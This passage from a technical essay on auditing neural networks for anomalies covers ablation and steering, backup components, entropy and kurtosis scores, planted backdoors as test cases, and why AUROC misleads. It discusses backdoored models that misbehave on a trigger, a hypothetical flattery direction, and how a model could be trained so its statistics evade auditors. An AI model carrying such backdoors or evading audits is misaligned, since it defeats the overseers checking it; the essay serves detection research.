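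The peak of the activation distribution is a natural replacement value for a suspected trigger neuron, because a rare trigger doesn't change the neuron's most common value. The mean would be almost the same in this case, but it would be a poor choice for a neuron whose values form two equal groups, since it would lie in the gap between them.

The auditor should ablate the neuron on prompts that mention 2024, because on ordinary text, ablating a neuron that matters for one prompt in 1,000 can change at most 0.1% of the responses. Ablating other neurons of similar size in the same layer shows how much change to expect from ablating any neuron.

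If removing a flagged component changes nothing, another component may have taken over its role. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two nodes, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Setting either node to 0 changes nothing because the other still carries the signal. Tested one at a time, both look irrelevant, although the output depends entirely on the pair. Researchers have found this kind of backup in real language models and call it the hydra effect.

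### Steering

Steering raises a component's activation instead of removing the component. In the example with A and B, setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output to 1, so steering reveals a role that ablation missed. The auditor could set the flagged neuron to its typical 2024 value in prompts that don't mention a date. If the model then shows the same unwanted behaviour as on 2024 prompts, setting the neuron to that value is enough to cause the behaviour, at least in those prompts.

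For a direction v, steering adds a multiple of v to the activation vector x, and ablation subtracts the projection, giving x − (v·x)v. A large enough push along almost any direction disrupts a model, much as exaggerating the weight change too far made the Jane Street model write gibberish. The auditor should therefore keep the projection onto v within the range that real inputs produce, and compare the effect with that of same-sized pushes along random directions.

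Steering within that range can still mislead an auditor. Suppose coordinate a is 1 for prompts about 2024 and −1 for others, but no later layer uses it. Coordinate b is 0 on every real input, but changing it would change the output. The direction (0.71, 0.71) separates the two kinds of prompt, so it looks like a direction for the year. Moving an ordinary prompt's projection to the value for 2024 adds (1, 1) to its activations, which raises b to 1 and changes the output. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the model uses this direction to process the year. Steering a and b separately would show that only b affects the output.

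### Unusual but inert, harmful but ordinary

The entropy score depends on a neuron's activations, not on the weights that carry them to the rest of the network. Setting those output weights to zero would make the neuron inert, and multiplying them by 100 might make it dominate the output, but neither change would affect its score.

A direction can similarly have little effect if later layers hardly read from it. Conversely, a harmful direction can have ordinary statistics. Suppose a model flatters users more when they sound more confident, and represents their confidence along a direction with a Gaussian distribution and average variance. Neither entropy nor singular values would flag that direction, but steering along it would change how much the model flatters users.

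A rare feature and an unwanted mechanism can both pass every control. Only their effects on the output distinguish them, and someone still has to decide which effects are unwanted.

| Outcome | Typical signs | Check that tells it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Rare feature | The top inputs share a word or topic, in more than one dataset | Ablation and steering change the output in ways that suit the word or topic |
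| Dead unit | The value is constant or nearly so | It stays constant on much more varied inputs, and its weights have not changed from the base model in a way that suggests a hidden trigger |
| Numerical artefact | Rounded, repeated values or a single extreme value determine the score | The score becomes ordinary with higher precision, other bins or another estimator |
| Data artefact | The top inputs are duplicates, padding or text from one source | The score becomes ordinary after removing those inputs, while the component shows no special effect on them |
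| Unwanted mechanism | The top inputs may look like those of a rare feature | Steering produces an unwanted behaviour, or ablation (including any backup components) removes it, and matched random components do neither |

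## Measuring accuracy without ground truth

Precision and recall are the usual measures of how well a detector works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly anomalous, and recall is the share of truly anomalous items that the detector flags. Both require a list of the truly anomalous items. Nobody has such a list for the neurons and directions of an ordinarily trained model, and it isn't obvious what should be on it.

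### Why there is no list

Labelling hundreds of thousands of components would be slow, but the larger problem is that people can reasonably disagree about the labels. Dong and colleagues point out that what counts as an outlier varies by application. The same is true of anomalous components, as three invented neurons from the earlier examples show.

| Neuron | Entropy shortfall (nats) | Excess kurtosis |
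|---|---|---|
| A: two equal groups of inputs, 6 standard deviations apart | 0.46 | −1.6 |
| B: 1% of inputs shifted by 6 standard deviations | 0.10 | 6.6 |
| C: ten values in a million, 30 standard deviations out | 0.004 | 7.9 |

Ranking by entropy shortfall gives the order A, B, C, and ranking by kurtosis gives C, B, A. Neither ranking is mistaken, because A has the lowest entropy and C has the heaviest tails, and more data would only confirm this. We can't determine from the activations alone which component should come first, because that depends on what someone is looking for. Someone checking for numerical errors would want C first, someone looking for a backdoor would want B, and someone looking for the neuron that best divides the data in two would want A.

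Dong and colleagues also assume that the outliers differ enough from the other data for a brute-force search with unlimited computing power to identify them approximately. Otherwise, they say, outlier detection is not a meaningful problem. A harmful direction with ordinary variance and a Gaussian distribution, like the one for flattery described earlier, does not meet this condition. No ranking based on these statistics could therefore reproduce a correct list of harmful components, even if an auditor had one.

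### What a stated purpose restores

One reply is that an auditor needs only a specific purpose, not a universal definition of "anomalous". For example, an auditor might want to find the neurons that cause a model to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a certain word. They can then ablate each of the top 50 neurons to test whether removing at least one of them stops this behaviour.

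Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025), in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, make a similar case for anomaly detection in general. They wrote a deliberately trivial detector that scores each data point by the share of its features that fall below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the training data. It came second among five detectors on ADBench, a standard collection of datasets, although its differences from the others were not statistically significant. The detector can't find a point in the middle of a ring of normal points, because neither coordinate of that point is extreme, but this weakness didn't show in the average over many unrelated datasets.

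One proposal is to test detectors within scenarios, which are groups of applications that share properties such as the type of anomaly, how common it is and whether labels are available. If a detector does well on one dataset, that is some evidence that it will do well on others in the same scenario. For example, the local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours, ranks low on ADBench overall but does best on anomalies that are unusual only compared with nearby points.

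For network components, a scenario might be a language model with a trigger that appears in less than 1% of its inputs, and no trusted data. If a ranking succeeds on several such models, we can have some confidence that it will work on the next one, but we would still know little about how well it finds sycophancy.

This reply is correct, but it helps least when auditors don't know what to look for, which is when unsupervised methods are most attractive. An auditor who can already produce the unwanted behaviour doesn't need an unsupervised ranking, because comparing activations with and without the behaviour is a more direct way to find its cause. Without a known behaviour, the auditor's purpose is something like "find anything harmful", and testing a ranking against that purpose requires someone to supply a set of harmful behaviours and count how many the ranking finds.

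Confirming that a flagged neuron causes a behaviour shows that the flag was correct, but not how many other harmful neurons the ranking missed, so recall remains unknown. Researchers have therefore tried several substitutes for a ground-truth list of harmful neurons.

### Planted anomalies

The most common substitute for ground truth is to train an unusual behaviour, such as a backdoor, into a model and see whether the method finds it. Researchers then know which models have the backdoor and which inputs contain its trigger, but they still don't know which components are responsible, because training determines how the network implements the behaviour.

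Zheng and colleagues give the most explicit definition of a backdoor neuron, which is a neuron whose sensitivity exceeds τ, a positive threshold that the researcher chooses. Sensitivity, as described earlier, is how much the loss on triggered images, measured against the correct labels, falls when that neuron alone is pruned. The choice of τ can decide the result. Suppose a layer has eight neurons whose sensitivities, ordered from the lowest entropy to the highest, are 1.20, 0, 0.02, 0.30, 0, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.08.

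| Threshold τ | Positions of the backdoor neurons in the ranking | AUROC of the entropy ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1, 4 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 1, 4, 6, 8 | 0.44 |

The same ranking of the same network is perfect, good or slightly worse than chance, depending on the threshold. Reporting the AUROC for a range of thresholds, or plotting every neuron's sensitivity against its score, would show this.

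The definition can also miss backdoors that don't depend on any single neuron. Two neurons that back each other up, like nodes A and B in the earlier example, both have a sensitivity of 0, so neither counts as a backdoor neuron at any threshold. Zheng and colleagues assume that at least one neuron's sensitivity exceeds some threshold, which rules out networks where every neuron involved in the backdoor has a complete backup. The definition can also miss a backdoor spread thinly over 100 neurons, since each neuron's sensitivity may be below the threshold.

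Some ordinary neurons may also be mislabelled as backdoor neurons. In the road-sign example, the trigger makes the network classify stop signs as speed limits. Removing a neuron that helps to recognise genuine speed-limit signs would make "speed limit" a less likely answer for every image, including the triggered ones. The loss on triggered images would fall, so the neuron would be labelled a backdoor neuron. Measuring the effect of removal on clean images as well would help to identify such cases.

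Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. A researcher usually adds one narrow behaviour in a separate round of training, with many examples of the trigger. In the main experiments described earlier, the trigger appeared in 10% of the training images for entropy pruning and in half of the examples for the fully fine-tuned language models. Researchers also tend to discard models that didn't learn the behaviour, because there would be nothing to detect, but this favours strong anomalies. Johnston and colleagues found that larger differences in behaviour were easier to detect, with some exceptions.

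They call their own manipulations "quite artificial" and expect real tasks to differ from them systematically, possibly so much that detectors do no better than chance. One of their results suggests that success may not carry over even from one planted anomaly to another. They tried a probe modelled on one that had worked well on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger. On the quirky version of Mistral, its average AUROC was only 0.64. The replication was inexact because they trained the probe on common misconceptions instead of deception.

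Research on time series gives a rough idea of how well a detector's performance on injected anomalies predicts its performance on real ones. *TSB-AutoAD* (Liu, Lee and Paparrizos, 2025) tested twelve versions of a method that adds artificial anomalies to the data and picks the detector that finds them best. Four of the twelve ranked above choosing a detector at random. The best version beat the random choice on only about 55% of the 308 test series, and the worst on 42%. The outcome depended on the kind of anomaly injected, such as a spike or a change of speed.

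Planted tests on networks would be more informative if researchers also ran a trivial score, such as each neuron's largest absolute value, on the same model. If the trivial score finds the planted neurons as well as the proposed method does, the anomaly was probably too easy to find. A random ranking is also a useful baseline. In *Worse than Random*, Rajabinasab and Chelly (2026) compared methods that select columns of a data table without labels, a task much like ranking neurons. Many of the leading methods did worse than a random selection of columns. That finding doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, but it shows that researchers in a field can develop elaborate methods without noticing that some of them are no better than chance.

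### Agreement between detectors

When two methods flag the same component, how strongly each result confirms the other depends on whether the methods make independent mistakes.

Johnston and colleagues compared the AUROC of two detectors that score prompts, the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, across tasks and layers, and found a correlation of 0.97. The AUROC of a third detector, which counts the sparse autoencoder components that are active on a prompt but never on the trusted data, had a correlation of 0.99 with that of the Mahalanobis distance. These correlations show that the detectors did well and badly on the same tasks, but not that they flagged the same prompts.

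The detectors sometimes all failed even when there was something to find. Llama 3.1 8B had learned the faulty rule for city populations, but the detectors' average AUROC on that task was 0.49, and the best one reached only 0.58. For Mistral, the average on the same task was 0.91. An auditor who ran several of these detectors on Llama and saw that none could separate the prompts might have concluded that the model was normal. Detectors that didn't score the activations directly also failed on this task, so using different information would not have helped.

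Across tasks, though, detectors based on different information agreed less. Johnston and colleagues also estimated how much each attention head affects the model's answer and looked for unusual patterns in these effects. The correlation with the Mahalanobis distance was only 0.60. Detectors based on activations sometimes did no better than chance where those based on effects did modestly better, and the reverse was much less common. Agreement between the two kinds is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between two statistics of the same activations. But simply combining the two kinds of information did not improve the results.

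*Towards Unsupervised Validation of Anomaly-Detection Models* (2024) proposes that a good set of detectors should agree closely on the strongest outliers but disagree on the exact order of the ordinary items, and reports that this pattern is a reliable sign of accuracy. The disagreement matters because near copies of one detector would agree on everything. Checking for this pattern could help an auditor avoid counting the same evidence twice, but it can't reveal an anomaly that every detector places among the ordinary items. Nor would it show whether a neuron that responds only to French is a problem, though several scores might correctly agree that it is unusual.

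### Choosing a method without labels

An auditor has to choose a score and settings such as the number of histogram bins, the layer and the cutoff. With labels, the auditor could try every combination and keep the best. Outlier detection researchers have looked for measures for making this choice without labels.

*A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested, on 39 datasets, seven families of measures for judging detectors without labels. It used each measure to pick one of 297 candidate models, made from eight detectors with various settings. It used labels only to grade the choices afterwards.

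Three of the families judge each candidate on its own. The first treats a candidate's scores as two clusters, outliers and the rest, and favours candidates whose clusters are compact and far apart. Ma and colleagues point out that a detector assigning 0 or 1 to each item at random would score very well on this measure. The second favours candidates whose scores for normal items lie close together, and the third checks whether the items with high scores are easy to separate from the others. None of the three did significantly better than picking a candidate at random, even though Ma and colleagues gave the clustering measures the true number of outliers in each dataset.

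The other four families favour candidates that agree with the rest of the pool. All four beat a random choice, but none significantly beat an isolation forest, a fast standard detector, with random settings. Average precision, the mean of the precision at each true outlier's position in the ranking, was 0.34 for a random choice, 0.37 to 0.40 for the agreement measures and 0.40 for the isolation forest. Ma and colleagues conclude that none of the measures would be useful in practice, since running 297 candidates to match one simple detector wastes effort. The advantage of agreement may also come partly from the pool, because isolation forests were both the strongest detector on average and the largest group, with 81 of the 297 candidates.

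Later results are mostly no better. In time-series tests by Liu and colleagues, a random choice ranked above all 23 selectors that used clustering, the spread of the scores, agreement between detectors, or combined rankings from several measures. Agreement measures ranked near the bottom, contrary to what Ma and colleagues had found. Liu and colleagues note that poor detectors can form a cluster of their own. Their measure compares each detector only with its nearest neighbours, so a few bad detectors that resemble each other could easily get the top score. The main version used by Ma and colleagues compared each detector with the whole pool.

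Averaging the detectors' scores did much better than selecting one detector. The mean of all the standardised scores beat a random choice of detector on 268 of the 308 series. This suggests that an auditor with several plausible rankings of neurons should combine them instead of guessing which is best. However, Liu and colleagues had tuned every detector on labelled series, and nobody seems to have tested averaging on network components.

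*Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (Li, Wang and van Leeuwen, 2025) is more optimistic. It uses a label-free measure to choose settings for algorithms that find unusual nodes in networks such as social graphs, and reports that this works for ten algorithms on various datasets. The approach may have succeeded because tuning a given algorithm is a narrower task than choosing between algorithms.

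Li and colleagues criticise earlier research because the developers of many methods described as unsupervised chose settings by looking at the labels, which makes the published results far too high. They cite a tenfold difference in the local outlier factor's performance from changing only the number of neighbours.

Research on network components has similar weaknesses. The best number of singular vectors for detecting poisoned code was found by retraining the model and testing it with the trigger, and LatentBiopsy chose its layer using the evaluation data. A fairer test would choose every setting on one group of models with planted anomalies and report results on another group with different behaviours and triggers.

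### Networks with known mechanisms

Researchers can also build a network whose workings they already know. They might set the weights by hand, translate a short program into weights, or train a small model on artificial data with known features. They can then describe what the components do without relying on ablation or interpreting the activations.

Two experiments covered earlier relied on such a description. Franco and colleagues used one to confirm that singular vectors matched features, and Korznikov and colleagues used one to find that most of their sparse autoencoders had missed nearly all the features. Without the list of true features, those autoencoders might have seemed successful because their reconstructions were fairly good.

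Knowing what every component does isn't enough to determine which ones are anomalous. For example, suppose a hand-built network reads yes-or-no descriptions of road signs. One neuron is on only when a sign is red, octagonal and marked "STOP". Another is on only when three parts of an attacker's sticker are all present. If each of these six properties occurs independently in 10% of inputs, each neuron is on for 0.1% of inputs. Their activations then have the same distribution, so any statistic of a single neuron's activations gives both neurons the same score. The builder knows what both neurons do, but calls only the sticker neuron anomalous because of what the network is for.

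Hand-built networks also tend to be small, with one role per neuron. A language model has far more specialist neurons and, if the superposition hypothesis is right, features that overlap. False alarms come from ordinary components like these, so the false-positive rate in a toy network is weak evidence of the rate in a large model. Hand-built networks are more useful for exposing failures, because there is little reason to trust a score on half a million neurons if it can't find a mechanism that fits its assumptions among 50.

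### Why a high AUROC can go with a poor list

Even with a perfect list of anomalous components, AUROC, the usual measure of accuracy, could be misleading because anomalous components are probably very rare. Suppose 20 of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are anomalous, and a score flags all 20 along with 1% of the ordinary neurons. Each anomalous neuron then ranks above at least 99% of the ordinary ones, so the AUROC is at least 0.99, even though about 4,600 of the flagged neurons are ordinary.

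One per cent of 458,732 ordinary neurons is 4,587. The auditor therefore receives a list of 4,607 neurons, of which 20 are anomalous, so the precision is 0.43%. At ten minutes per neuron, reading the whole list would take 768 hours, or about 19 working weeks.

The ranking is still valuable, because one in 230 neurons on the list is anomalous, compared with one in 23,000 in the model as a whole. But the AUROC depends little on where in the list the 20 anomalous neurons are. If they come first, the AUROC is 1 and the auditor finds them all in an afternoon. If they come after all 4,587 ordinary neurons, the AUROC is still 0.99, but the auditor has to read for months before finding any. Average precision is 100% in the first case and about 0.2% in the second, so it reflects the auditor's workload much better. Liu and colleagues also warn that the AUROC can overstate a detector's performance,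 and use a measure based on precision and recall instead.

The false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.0044% for half of the flagged neurons to be anomalous, assuming all 20 anomalous neurons are still flagged. Keeping only the neurons that a second ranking also flags could raise precision, but the gain depends heavily on how correlated the two rankings' mistakes are. Suppose the second ranking also flags all 20 anomalous neurons and 1% of the ordinary ones. If its mistakes are independent of the first ranking's, only about 46 ordinary neurons will be on both lists, and precision will rise to 30%. If both rankings flag the same ordinary neurons, precision will stay at 0.43%.

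In practice, the auditor doesn't know how many neurons are anomalous. In the next table, only the number of anomalous neurons changes. The score is the same as before and flags all of them, along with 1% of the other neurons.

| Anomalous neurons in the model | Neurons flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,588 | 0% |
| 2 | 4,590 | 0.04% |
| 20 | 4,607 | 0.43% |
| 200 | 4,786 | 4.2% |

The lists are almost equally long, so an auditor can't tell from their length whether the model contains 20 anomalous neurons or none. Inspecting a random sample of unflagged neurons isn't a practical way to estimate recall either. If a ranking missed all 20 anomalous neurons, the auditor would have to inspect about 64,000 randomly chosen neurons to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

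### What it means to find nothing

An auditor who finds only specialists and dead neurons at the top of a ranking has some evidence against a backdoor, but perhaps very little. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a backdoor. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 5% if the procedure would find half of all backdoors, but only to 9% if it would find one in ten.

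The procedure's recall is the share of backdoors it would find, which is unknown for natural models. Tests on planted anomalies can provide an estimate, but few studies include enough different behaviours to make it precise. AuditBench, for example, covers only 14 hidden behaviours. Even a method that found all 14 might, at 95% confidence, miss up to 19% of behaviours of the same kind, and nobody knows how much worse it would do on other kinds.

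An audit can miss an anomaly in many ways. The data may not contain the trigger, the relevant component may rank just below the last one the auditor checked, or the behaviour may depend on many components that each look ordinary. The auditor may also read the top inputs of the right neuron and wrongly conclude that its function is specialised but harmless. Someone who knows which statistics auditors use can also train a model so that those statistics look normal.
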